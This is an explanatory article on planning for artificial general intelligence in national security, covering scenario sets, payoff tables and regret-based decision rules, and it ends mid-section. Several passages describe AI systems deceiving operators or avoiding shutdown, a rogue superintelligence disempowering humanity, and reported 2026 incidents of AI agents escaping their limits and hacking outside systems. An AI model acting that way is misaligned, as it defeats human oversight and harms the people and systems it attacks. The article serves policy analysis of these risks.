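# No-regret options and hedges in national-security scenarios of artificial general intelligence

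## What AGI scenario sets are and how security officials use them

A scenario set is a small group of descriptions of possible futures that differ on a few chosen uncertainties and that planners consider together. Security think tanks and some governments write these sets about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable work. They write them for defense and intelligence officials and usually include advice on what to do before anyone knows which future will occur.

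Officials need the advice early because their own decisions are slow. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011) described a US Department of Defense in which decisions on requirements, budgets and purchases took years, and moving from concept to mass production took decades. The department expected to use a tank or a destroyer for at least 20 years after that. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from about two years to several decades away. If AGI comes in 2028, a weapons program that starts now will probably deliver nothing in time. If it comes in 2050, a crash program that starts now may produce equipment and rules for a kind of AI that nobody builds.

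Much of the material comes from three organizations. RAND, a large US policy research organization, has a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI that studies strategy for a world with AGI. The center has run hundreds of simulated crises, in some of which players act as RAND's version of the National Security Council's top officials. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, gathered about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) is the record of a forum that brought some 80 people from government, industry and research to the US Capitol in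 September 2025.

### AGI, superintelligence and loss of control

Writers on AGI agree on the general idea but disagree on how capable a system must be to qualify. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask for human-level proficiency in "most or all relevant cognitive capabilities", and picture a virtual worker that performs at expert level any task a person can do at a computer. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) prefer to define AGI economically, as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models largely drafted their RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and researchers checked it. Some speakers at the Washington forum cared less about the label than about particular thresholds, such as when AI can automate much of AI research.

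Forecast dates for AGI depend heavily on how it is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", a concept similar to AGI, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Two officials who quote "expert timelines" may therefore have different events in mind. A system can also exist inside a company for some time before it reaches ordinary users, and longer still before it changes an economy or a military balance. Sarma and colleagues argue that, for dangerous capabilities, the date that matters is when the system first exists, since it may do harm before anyone deploys it widely.

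Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability in most or all cognitive work. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat AGI as a brief stage before ASI, because whoever has one human-level system can almost immediately run many copies of it in parallel, working around the clock and thinking faster than people do. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 US practitioners, most of them current or former government employees. The median respondent expected a longer gap between AGI and ASI, of about five years, and twenty respondents thought the transition would never happen.

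A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its operators did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct AI systems or shut them down. Speakers at the Washington forum described how misalignment could lead to loss of control: a system working toward a goal over a long period, with little supervision, might deceive its operators or avoid shutdown because doing so helps it reach the goal. People can also lose control when every system does what its user wants. In what Cass-Beggs and da Mota call gradual disempowerment, competition pushes firms and ministries to hand over more and more decisions to AI until people have little influence over the economy or politics.

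For security planners, the important distinction is between rivalry and misalignment scenarios. In a rivalry scenario, AI obeys its operators and the main danger is another state or group. In a misalignment scenario, the main danger is an AI with goals that nobody intended and nobody can correct. Defense ministries have long experience with rivals but almost none with misaligned AI.

### Forecasts, scenarios and deep uncertainty

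A scenario describes a future and its consequences, and its author need not think it likely, whereas a forecast attaches a date or a probability to an event. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set aside for a while how likely the scenarios are and consider "What if they occurred?"

Some scenarios are single detailed stories, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021). The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, contrasts that story with sets that have several branches. Its own set has five futures, arranged by how fast AI advances and how far a few developers dominate it. The Canadian workshop added a third uncertainty, whether people can control the systems, and chose five scenarios from 30 combinations. Its organizers picked them to bring out neglected dangers, so a set like this is not a probability distribution in which each future has a one-in-five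 chance.

Planners use scenarios rather than probability estimates under deep uncertainty, when experts agree on neither the probabilities nor a model for deriving them. A coin toss is uncertain but not deeply uncertain, because everybody knows the odds. Danzig explains deep uncertainty with a scale from Hugh Courtney, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey. At the lowest level, a planner has one clear view of the future, as the Pentagon does of its manpower costs over the next few months. At the next level, there is a short list of possible outcomes, such as Congress passing a new military budget, extending the old one for a while, or doing neither. Above that is a range, such as next year's total budget give or take some billions. At the top, the range has no limits, and the planner may not even know which variables matter.

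AGI belongs near the top. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timing and risk. The practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed were just as divided. Asked how likely it is that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, they gave a median answer of 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers stretched from 15 to 75 percent and tended to bunch at the two ends. On whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, 39 percent were confident and 39 percent skeptical. An official who planned around the median would be using a number that rather few of the respondents hold. (The sample was one of convenience, recruited through professional networks, and may contain too many people who already worry about AI. That is a reason to distrust the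 median more than the disagreement.)

Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials treat AGI forecasts as defense planners treat a war over Taiwan. Planners disagree about how likely such a war is, but they prepare responses anyway because it is plausible and its consequences would be large. Cass-Beggs and da Mota similarly argue that even a five percent chance of AGI or ASI within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan. This is a good argument for having a plan, but a much weaker guide to how much to spend on it. A five percent chance and a fifty percent chance both justify a few months of staff work, but not the same budget. Officials deciding whether to commit large sums therefore need to consider the probabilities that the scenarios set aside.

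### AI capability and timelines in late 2026

Forecasts published in late 2026 put AGI anywhere from two to more than twenty years away, though recent experience favored those who had expected fast progress. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that AGI could arrive by 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, explains that Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. The median date among the practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues was 2032. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*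 (2026), but for a demanding milestone: AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Individual forecasters also change their estimates. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, and their group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Loss of control was also no longer just a theoretical concern. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that in July and August 2026, developers and testers disclosed several incidents in which AI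 models broke out of the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems, in some cases hacking from start to finish without help.

### The older tradition of planning for failed predictions

Defense planners faced the same problem long before AGI. Danzig, then chairman of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that long-term predictions about security will usually fail and that the Pentagon should buy its equipment on that assumption. He cited Philip Tetlock's study of 284 experts, who answered more than 27,000 questions about politics and economics and did little better than crude rules of thumb. He also listed events that American planners in 1990 had failed to foresee, from the breakup of the Soviet Union to the September 11 attacks. Since the 1960s the Pentagon had measured most of its investments against one scenario, a Soviet invasion of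 Western Europe, on the theory that forces fit for the hardest case could handle every lesser one. That theory failed in Iraq, where the Abrams tank burned too much fuel for the available supply lines and armored personnel carriers were badly exposed to roadside bombs. Danzig proposed several ways to reduce the need for prediction. He recommended that officials decide faster but postpone choices that can wait, that factories be able to switch products, that equipment be adaptable and some of it cheap enough to replace soon, and that several designs compete. One of his examples is a Pentagon research program whose managers prepared a production method so that they did not need to predict the virus. The program showed that it could make a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks.

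Danzig thought scenario sets were good practice. He wrote that scenarios are useful for testing strategies, but "They do not provide the strategies," a limit that also applies to AGI scenarios. He also cited RAND analysts who considered any small selection of scenarios arbitrary and used software to generate thousands or even millions of them. The same objection applies to a set of five AGI futures written by hand.

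A milder form of the old theory of the hardest case has also returned. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for the more challenging AGI scenarios partly because, in their experience, the resulting tools often work in easier ones. That may be true of a test laboratory or a crisis communications line, but it is less convincing as a general rule because AGI scenarios can't all be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. An uncontrollable superintelligence is a different problem from a hostile state that controls one, and preparing for either could leave a government badly equipped for the other.

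### What officials receive

The advice comes in four kinds, which differ in how much they depend on which future arrives. No-regret actions are supposed to depend on it least. A typical candidate is building a government's own capacity to test AI models. In the strict sense, a no-regret action is at least as good as doing nothing in every scenario considered, after all its costs are counted. The phrase is often used more loosely. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* uses it for investments that could benefit societies today whether or not a new risk appears, and participants in the Federation of American Scientists forum applied it to steps that improve preparedness without confident predictions about timelines. Neither wording mentions costs, which can make a proposal that sounds harmless fail the strict test.

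A hedge uses resources now to limit a government's losses if one particular scenario occurs. For instance, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments outside the leading AI powers to lay the foundations of agreements that the United States and China could join later. This work would be very valuable if a crisis persuaded the two countries to seek an agreement, but the diplomats' time would be largely wasted if they never wanted one.

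Indicator lists name the observable signs that one scenario is becoming more likely than another. Some include triggers, which are levels at which officials should review a decision or carry out a plan. Sarma and colleagues offer two triggers: AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. They argue that either one should make planners revise any strategy that relies on AGI being far away.

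A contingency plan sets out who will respond to a named event, on what authority and with what means. Mitre (2025), a vice president at RAND, argued for such plans before a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. Mitre asked what the government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the best one percent of human programmers. Mitre wanted plans for that sort of surprise, for a sudden Chinese lead and for a loss of control. More than a year later, respondents to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues still knew of no mechanism for turning a warning sign of lost control into a decision.

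## How an option is scored across several futures

An analyst can compare options across a set of scenarios using a payoff table. Each row is an option, each column is a scenario, and each cell holds a number for how well things turn out if a government takes that option and that scenario occurs. Anyone who calls a recommendation "no-regret" or "robust" is making a claim about one row of such a table, even if they never write the table down.

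The scores in the table below are invented for illustration. They run from 0 to 10, where higher is better, and already account for each option's costs and other drawbacks. In the plateau scenario, AI progress stalls well short of AGI. In the rivalry scenario, the main danger is another state, and in the misalignment scenario, it is the AI itself. "Resilience" means measures such as securing computer networks and preparing for epidemics. "Accelerate" is a national program to reach AGI first, "Slow and coordinate" is an agreement with other states to limit development, and "Wait" means doing nothing new.

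| Option | Plateau | Rivalry | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Accelerate | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Slow and coordinate | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Wait | 8 | 2 | 1 |

An option weakly dominates another if it scores at least as high in every scenario and higher in at least one. Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), and the hard problem is how to choose among the rest. None of the four options in this table is dominated, so the table alone doesn't settle the choice. Even Wait, which does badly in two futures, is the best choice in the plateau.

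### Rules for choosing an option

In the formulas that follow, u(a, s) is the score of option a in scenario s.

If planners can give each scenario a probability p(s), the standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average score weighted by probability:

Expected value of a = the sum, over all scenarios s, of p(s) × u(a, s)

In the illustrative table, the best option depends on how likely misalignment is. If the plateau and rivalry share the remaining probability equally, Accelerate has the highest expected value (6.8) when the probability of misalignment is 15 percent, Resilience (5.7) when it is 33 percent, and Slow and coordinate (6.75) when it is 75 percent. The range from 15 to 75 percent covers the middle half of the answers that practitioners gave Tkeshelashvili and colleagues about AI operating outside human control. Practitioners who agree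 on every score in the table could therefore still prefer different policies because they disagree about this probability.

Under deep uncertainty, planners may not want to use probabilities at all. The maximin rule does without them. It looks only at the worst score of each option and chooses the option whose worst score is highest:

Maximin: choose the a with the highest value of (min over s of u(a, s))

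The worst scores are 5 for Resilience, 3 for Slow and coordinate, 1 for Wait and 0 for Accelerate, so a planner who follows maximin chooses Resilience. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this kind of rule because he was concerned about how to specify probabilities. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recounts that Leonard Savage, another statistician, called it "ultrapessimistic".

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe a case in which maximin's pessimism leads to a strange choice. If every option does badly in one disaster scenario, that scenario determines which option is chosen, even when the options hardly differ in it. Some people think misalignment is such a scenario, because almost nothing a government did beforehand will matter once an uncontrollable superintelligence exists. If Slow and coordinate scored 1 under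 misalignment and every other option scored 0, maximin would select Slow and coordinate, and the planner would give up six points in the rivalry scenario to gain one under misalignment.

Savage's own proposal, in 1951, was to measure each option against the best that anyone could have done in the same scenario. The shortfall is the option's regret:

Regret of a in s = (max over all options b of u(b, s)) − u(a, s)

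Minimax regret: choose the a with the lowest value of (max over s of the regret of a in s)

The best scores in the three columns of the original table are 8, 9 and 8. Subtracting each option's score from the best score in the same column gives the following regrets.

| Option | Plateau | Rivalry | Misalignment | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Accelerate | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
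| Slow and coordinate | 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Resilience has the smallest maximum regret, although it is not the best option in any scenario. In the version where misalignment is almost hopeless, the choice of option makes little difference in the misalignment scenario, so it can produce little regret there. Minimax regret then favors Accelerate, whose largest regret is only 1. Anderson and Zachary compared minimax regret with the rule that considers only the worst cost, using random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and every cost drawn between 0 and 1. The average cost was slightly lower for minimax regret, at 0.329 compared with 0.343.

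Finally, planners can decide in advance what result would be good enough and look for the option that achieves it in the most scenarios. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. For a threshold t:

Satisficing score of a = the number of scenarios s in which u(a, s) ≥ t

With a threshold of 5, Resilience passes in all three scenarios and no other option passes in more than two. With a threshold of 7, Resilience passes in none, and Accelerate passes in two, the most of any option. A ministry that calls its preferred program robust should therefore say what standard the program has to meet.

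### No-regret, low-regret and robust options

The term "no-regret" spread through climate policy around 1990. It described measures, such as saving energy, that would pay for themselves even if global warming turned out to be harmless. The test was demanding because it counted a measure's costs but ignored the benefit its supporters cared about most. The AGI equivalent would be a policy worth its cost even if AGI never arrives. In the illustrative table, Resilience fails this test because it scores 6 in the plateau, where waiting scores 8.

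*Strategy Under Uncertainty* (Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, 1997) sorts a company's moves by their payoffs across scenarios. Big bets bring large gains in some scenarios and large losses in others. Options, such as a pilot project or a license for a new technology, cost little at first, and the company can expand them if the market develops well. No-regrets moves, such as cutting costs, gathering intelligence on competitors and building skills, have a positive payoff in any scenario.

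A positive payoff is fairly clear for a company, which can compare an investment with keeping its money, but less clear for a government scoring national security from 0 to 10. In the illustrative table, every option except Accelerate scores above zero in every column, so a careless reader of Courtney and colleagues could call all the others no-regrets moves, including Wait. The strict definition avoids this problem by comparing each option with doing nothing, and none of the three active policies in the table meets it.

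A no-regret option in this sense can still have a lot of regret in Savage's sense. Suppose Resilience were cheaper and scored 8 in the plateau. It would then match or beat waiting in every future, and a government should prefer it to doing nothing. But if rivalry arrived, the government would still be three points worse off than if it had accelerated. An option has zero regret everywhere only if it is the best choice in every scenario, and in that case nobody needs the scenarios to decide. Proving that a measure is no-regret shows that it is better than inaction, but not that it deserves the money more than another program does.

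With its original scores, Resilience might count as low-regret, since it loses to waiting in only one scenario, and by two points. Whether that loss is small depends on whether a point stands for, say, the price of a training course or ten years of spending on defenses that nobody needed. Calling an option "robust" is a still weaker claim about any single scenario, because it requires only acceptable results across a wide range of futures. Resilience never scores below 5, so it is robust if a 5 is acceptable.

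If an option really is no-regret, officials can fund it without discussing which future is likely. Low-regret and robust options involve a loss in at least one future, so someone has to judge whether that loss is worth accepting.

### Sensitivity to the choice of scenarios and options

Resilience wins under minimax regret only because of the misalignment column. Without that column, the regrets of Accelerate are 1 and 0, and those of Resilience are 2 and 3, so Accelerate wins with a maximum regret of 1. A defense ministry that used the same scores and rule but considered only a plateau and a contest with a rival state would therefore conclude that it should race. Leaving a scenario out has a larger effect here than giving it a low probability would have in many expected-value calculations, because an omitted scenario does not count at all.

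Anderson and Zachary show that this sensitivity is general. When a decision consists of n continuous quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios are enough to determine the minimax answer. If a ministry is choosing a single number, such as the size of a budget, two scenarios can determine the result, however many others the planners wrote. They argue that planners who use the minimax rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities are in many cases making an equally arbitrary choice of a very small number of scenarios instead.

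Minimax regret also gives a lost point the same weight in every column. But misalignment may end in human extinction, while a plateau may end in some wasted spending. If a point in the misalignment column is worth more than twice as much as a point elsewhere, Resilience's largest regret rises above 6, and Slow and coordinate becomes the minimax choice. So the case for Resilience depends on a specific assumption about how bad misalignment would be compared with losing to a rival, and people who disagree about AGI policy often disagree about this.

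Adding an option can also change how minimax regret ranks the existing options. Suppose options a and b score (6, 4) and (4, 7) across two scenarios. The best scores are 6 and 7, so the largest regret is 3 for a and 2 for b, and the minimax-regret choice is b. Adding an option c with scores (10, 0) raises the best score in the first scenario to 10. The largest regret is then 4 for a, 6 for b and 7 for c, so the choice changes from b to a, even though the scores of a and b are the same as before.

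This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that an option nobody picks should not affect the choice among the others. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the objection in 1954, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) treats the violation as well known. But the economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that obeying such an axiom is not in itself a sound basis for judging a rule, and *Econometrics For Decision Making* also concludes that the violation is no good reason to dismiss minimax regret. This defense has some merit, because if c is available, a planner who picks b gives up the chance to score 10 in the first scenario, and it seems reasonable to count that.

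The defense is much weaker if the person who wants option a to win also writes the list of options. Anderson and Zachary warn about this in public procurement, where firms propose the projects that a planner compares. AGI scenario reports have a similar risk, because the same team often writes the futures and proposes the responses. The Canadian workshop's focus on neglected dangers was legitimate, but a different purpose would have produced different columns. A team can reach its preferred conclusion without noticing, by describing in detail the futures in which its favorite policies are useful.

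Omitting an option can matter as much as adding one. If the illustrative table did not include Slow and coordinate, the best score in the misalignment column would fall from 8 to 5, and so would the largest regret of Accelerate. Accelerate would look less dangerous only because the alternative was not listed. Resilience would still win, with a largest regret of 3. An added option can change the choice among the others only if it is the best in some scenario, so readers can check for such effects by finding the option with the top score in each column and asking whether a government could carry it out. If the major powers would never agree to slow down, the 8 in the misalignment column is a poor standard for judging the other policies.

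Expected value does not have the problem of irrelevant options, and Savage himself later proved that anyone who follows certain reasonable axioms must act as if maximizing expected utility with some set of probabilities. But expected value needs probabilities that practitioners do not agree on, and an average can hide a disastrous result in a single future. A sensible planner would probably score the options under several rules and distrust an option that ranks first under only one.

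### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, a method developed by researchers at RAND, uses many more scenarios and looks for weaknesses in the first answer. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert 2019) describes it as a way to use computation to make better decisions rather than better predictions. The method grew out of work in the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper recall that they were working separately on climate change and on eastern European countries' move to market economies, while Steve Bankes was studying how imperfect computer models could still inform policy, including decisions about future wars.

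In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes define a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures, judged by several sets of values. They demonstrated their method on economic growth and pollution in the 21st century. They first listed the actions governments could take, the uncertainties outside governments' control and the measures of success. They then built a computer model to calculate the result of any action in any of the futures.

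One candidate strategy, "Slight Speed-Up", made pollution per unit of output fall one percentage point faster each year in both rich and poor regions. The team ran it across a grid of 121 futures with different rates of economic growth and technological improvement. The strategy had little regret in almost every future when judged by a development index for rich countries alone, but it failed badly on an index that covered the whole world and included the environment wherever the economy grew faster than technology reduced pollution. The team tried 16 fixed strategies of this type, and each failed over a wide range of futures on at least one measure.

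The analysts therefore amended the strategy. They replaced the fixed effort with an environmental target and let governments adjust their policies each year to meet it. Using a computer search for the worst case, they found a future in which reducing pollution in poor countries cost about ten times as much as in the past, and governments kept to the target while those economies collapsed. The next amendment, "Safety Valve", relaxed the target whenever the annual cost went above one percent of GDP. This version did well in most futures, but in another search the analysts found some in which it allowed pollution to cause deadly epidemics.

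At some point a team runs out of time or ideas. Lempert and colleagues stopped with Safety Valve and tested it in 2,278 futures, of which 51 produced high regret. They found that another strategy would become the better choice only if each of those 51 were nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures. The 51 would then have a combined probability of a little under 20 percent, compared with about 2 percent if all the futures were equally likely. The method uses probability only at this last stage, as a single question that officials can debate.

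The same demonstration is a reason for caution about small scenario sets. Lempert and colleagues reproduced three well-known futures from the Global Scenarios Group, which campaigned for sustainable development. Slight Speed-Up performed well in all three, on every measure. An official with only those scenarios could reasonably have called it robust, but it could fail catastrophically in a variant of the gloomiest one with slightly different assumptions. Good results in five AGI futures are some evidence in a policy's favor, but its results may be quite different in similar futures. Lempert and colleagues consider it safer to include some implausible scenarios than to leave out an important one, since analysts can always remove a scenario after examining it.

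Courtney and colleagues gave companies almost the opposite advice. They recommended using only a few scenarios because juggling more than four or five tends to hinder decisions. Both views are reasonable, since a committee can discuss five scenarios but not 2,278. A planning team could use a computer, or a larger group of critics, to search for failures and then write up the few futures that change the choice.

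Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, used this method to plan which mix of munitions the US military should buy, and found one strategy that was robust over a wide range of futures. For AI, Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends the method as an alternative to relying on disputed forecasts. Mengesha argues that the safety policies of AI companies deal well with decisions inside one company but poorly with shocks that involve many organizations. The article proposes a public register of planned responses but does not score policies.

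A workshop can follow the same steps without a computer model. In the illustrative table, Accelerate fails in the misalignment scenario. Participants might amend it to require that the program stop if tests show that its systems deceive their operators. If they scored the new version at 6, 8 and 4, its largest regret would be 4, half the original's and one point more than Resilience's. That result depends on whether a government in a race would stop, so critics should challenge that assumption next.

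### Regret in a study of carbon policy

Climate economists have taken the calculation of regret much further than anyone has for AGI. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) asked how fast the world should cut emissions when experts disagree about the right model. They built 100 model structures by combining five projections of population and the economy, two climate models, two sets of assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming. They calculated the best emissions policy for each structure, then tested every policy in all 100 structures, which produced a payoff table with 10,000 cells.

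The policy with the smallest maximum regret cut emissions quickly and reached full decarbonization in 2050, earlier than about 80 percent of the candidates. Peak warming under this policy averaged 2.2°C across the structures and never exceeded 2.6°C, compared with an average of 2.6°C and a maximum of 5°C across all the policies. Fast cuts did better mainly because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and about fifteen times as much at the extreme. The largest regrets came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

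Rennels and colleagues also calculated a policy that maximized average welfare, with equal weight for every structure. It reached full decarbonization almost thirty years later. They attribute the difference to moving from expected value to avoiding regret, but part of it must come from the different lists of policies that the calculations used. The policy they found with the lowest average regret also reached full decarbonization in 2050. With equal weights, the policy with the lowest average regret on a given list always has the highest average welfare too, because the best achievable result in each structure is the same for every policy. The two calculations therefore disagreed only because the regret rules chose from the 100 policies that each suited one model, whereas the welfare calculation was not limited to those. The list of options affects the answer even in a careful quantitative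 study, and the comparison does not show how much of the thirty years comes from the list and how much from aversion to regret.

The study acknowledges other limits. Its policies never change as people learn more, and it leaves out climate tipping points. Even so, a planner working on AGI would envy models explicit enough for critics to identify what is missing. Climate economists have had a long time to reach this stage. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) traces DICE, the most popular of these models, through many versions since 1992.

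AGI researchers have no comparable collection of models for estimating how a policy, such as a testing agency or a limit on computing power, would turn out in each future. They also lack an agreed measure for comparing a lost war with a loss of control over AI. Any scores would have to come from judgment, which is too imprecise to justify calculating regret to two decimal places. Rough scores would still be useful if a scenario team published them beside its recommendations, because readers could remove a column, double the weight of another or add an omitted option, and see whether the same policy still came first.

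## How one scenario set produced its recommendations

Climate economists can calculate regret, but teams that write AGI scenarios usually reach their recommendations by discussion. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on the Ottawa workshop, is a useful example because it includes each step. It describes five futures for 2030, lists policy responses for each, and merges the responses into six recommendations. Some of the responses would help in one future and do harm in another, but the final list doesn't show which ones.

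### From thirty combinations to five scenarios

Cass-Beggs and da Mota built their scenarios from three variables. One is the speed of progress, which has five possible paths. In a stall, AI in 2030 is barely more capable than in 2026. In a plateau, it improves until it hits a bottleneck on a few key abilities. On the fast path, progress continues steadily, and AGI is still years or decades away in 2030. On the accelerating path, AI increasingly automates AI research, and AGI exists by 2030. On the exponential path, many AGI systems working in parallel have produced superintelligence by then.

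One of the other two variables is whether people can reliably make AI systems do what they intend. The other is the number of leading developers. There may be many (ten or more companies with similar systems), two (perhaps one project each in the United States and China), or a single company or country with a lead that nobody can close. Five paths, two levels of control and three possibilities for the number of developers make 30 combinations.

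In choosing among these scenarios, the two authors preferred extreme ones, which they consider harder to handle and more neglected. They treated the plateau and the fast path as nearly interchangeable, because people living through a plateau could not be sure it would last. They skipped the AGI path because they expect that stage to be brief. For the slower paths they kept only the controllable versions, partly because weaker systems seem easier to control and partly because people adopt controllable systems more widely, which makes misuse and dependence bigger problems. They included controllable superintelligence because some companies and policy makers are aiming for it, although the authors think it highly unlikely on short timelines.

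These rules produced five scenarios. In AI Stall, the technology stops improving but spreads through the economy. In Precarious Precipice, AI outperforms people at many tasks, and the world may be one breakthrough away from AGI. In Hypercompetition, rival companies or governments each control a superintelligence. In Hyperpower, only one company or government controls a superintelligence, and it can dominate everyone else. In Rogue ASI, nobody can control the superintelligence, and it eventually disempowers or destroys humanity.

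The paper presents three of its five scenarios as unlikely. It calls the assumption behind the stall "highly unrealistic" and describes both scenarios with controllable superintelligence in similar terms. These judgments matter because the paper later gives some of its advice for the other two scenarios without the original conditions.

### Futures that the selection left out

Two of the selection rules removed half of the grid. Skipping the AGI path eliminated six combinations, and dropping the uncontrollable versions of the three slower paths eliminated nine more.

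If the AGI stage lasts as long as the median practitioner in the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expected, a government could serve a full term in a world where software can do almost any desk job and nobody has a superintelligence. The closest scenario is Precarious Precipice, and some of its advice on economic disruption would still apply. But AI in that scenario still lacks some important abilities, so officials get no practice in thinking about armed forces or ministries that could replace most of their staff with software.

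Leaving out uncontrollable systems below superintelligence looks like a larger mistake after the events of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an AI startup, without any human telling them to, according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and Google then made disclosures about their own models, and a San Francisco laboratory reported that an AI agent had tried and failed to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. None of these systems was a superintelligence. Officials can do a good deal about such incidents, including investigating them and requiring companies to test dangerous models on computers without internet access, a precaution that an international group of scientists urged in October.

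Cass-Beggs and da Mota mention accidents and agents that could escape control in the Precarious Precipice scenario, and their general list of responses includes monitoring AI incidents. But their only scenario built around a loss of control begins with a superintelligence, when they think it is probably too late to stop the system. An official who worked through all five scenarios could conclude that control failures are either minor or catastrophic.

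### The responses under each scenario

The table below groups the responses that Cass-Beggs and da Mota list under each scenario. A dash means they list no response of that kind for that scenario.

| Subject | AI Stall | Precarious Precipice | Hypercompetition | Hyperpower | Rogue ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of AI | Encourage it widely | Promote reliable tools; agree on limits if adoption goes too far | – | – | – |
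| Economic disruption | Retrain and support workers | Reduce sudden gaps within and between countries | – | – | – |
| Cyber and biological defenses | Strengthen | Strengthen | – | – | – |
| International cooperation | Rules on autonomous weapons | Curb dangerous systems and arms races | Prevent war between ASI powers | Explore sharing control among rival powers | Global cooperation on prevention |
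| Limits on AI research | – | Monitor it; be able to slow or pause work on AGI | – | – | Prevent uncontrollable ASI |
| Control of AI developers | – | – | Better corporate governance; state control before ASI | Checks on companies and governments | – |
| Emergency response | – | – | – | – | Detect and contain a rogue system |

International cooperation is the only subject that appears in all five columns, but it means something different in each. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have many ordinary members. An arrangement for sharing one superintelligence would need rival military powers that could threaten each other with retaliation if one of them tried to seize it. An agreement that nobody may build a superintelligence would leave nothing to share while it held. Diplomats could prepare for several of these at once by building contacts and developing verification methods, but at some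 point they would have to choose which treaty to draft.

Cyber and biological defenses appear in the first two columns. Elsewhere the authors call them essential at all levels of AI development, and the participants who discussed Rogue ASI also asked for strong cyber defenses. This advice is hard to reconcile with the assumption that anyone who controls a superintelligence has "effective omnipotence" over anyone who doesn't. A hospital with well-protected computers would be little safer from an omnipotent attacker. The argument for these defenses is much stronger in the two scenarios without superintelligence and, in the other scenarios, during any years before superintelligence exists.

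Checks on AI developers probably belong in more columns than the lists show. A blog post critical of the Canadian report, flyingpenguin's *The AI Crisis Is the Governance* (2026), argues that companies are already capturing the bodies meant to oversee them and that this does not require AGI. Its evidence includes Pentagon contracts of $200 million each for Anthropic, Google and xAI. Contracts of that size fall far short of controlling a government, but the workshop participants who discussed AI Stall also feared companies that operate above the law.

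Most of the dashes in the table therefore mean that an effect was not assessed, not that it was zero. Cass-Beggs and da Mota asked what would help in each future, but not what the same measure would do in the other four. This is like filling in a payoff table only where an option does well.

### Conflicting advice on adoption

In the AI Stall scenario, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments encourage people and businesses to use AI widely, because the technology has become fairly reliable and brings economic growth. In Precarious Precipice, they warn that a country that adopts too little AI falls behind its competitors, while one that adopts too much may come to depend on systems that fail together, or may gradually hand its important decisions to machines. They doubt that any country could keep adoption at a sensible middle level alone, since its competitors would face the same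 pressure, so they suggest international limits if necessary.

They try to reconcile the two by promoting only *reliable* AI. This works well against accidents but poorly against gradual disempowerment, which does not depend on any system failing. It might even speed up disempowerment because, as they say, people adopt reliable systems more.

A minister also could not simply follow the advice for a stall and change course later. Participants who discussed Precarious Precipice warned that once people fully automate a task, they forget how to do it by hand. The minister might not know when to change course either, because experts in that scenario still disagree about whether progress is slowing down or speeding up.

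### Conflicting advice on state control

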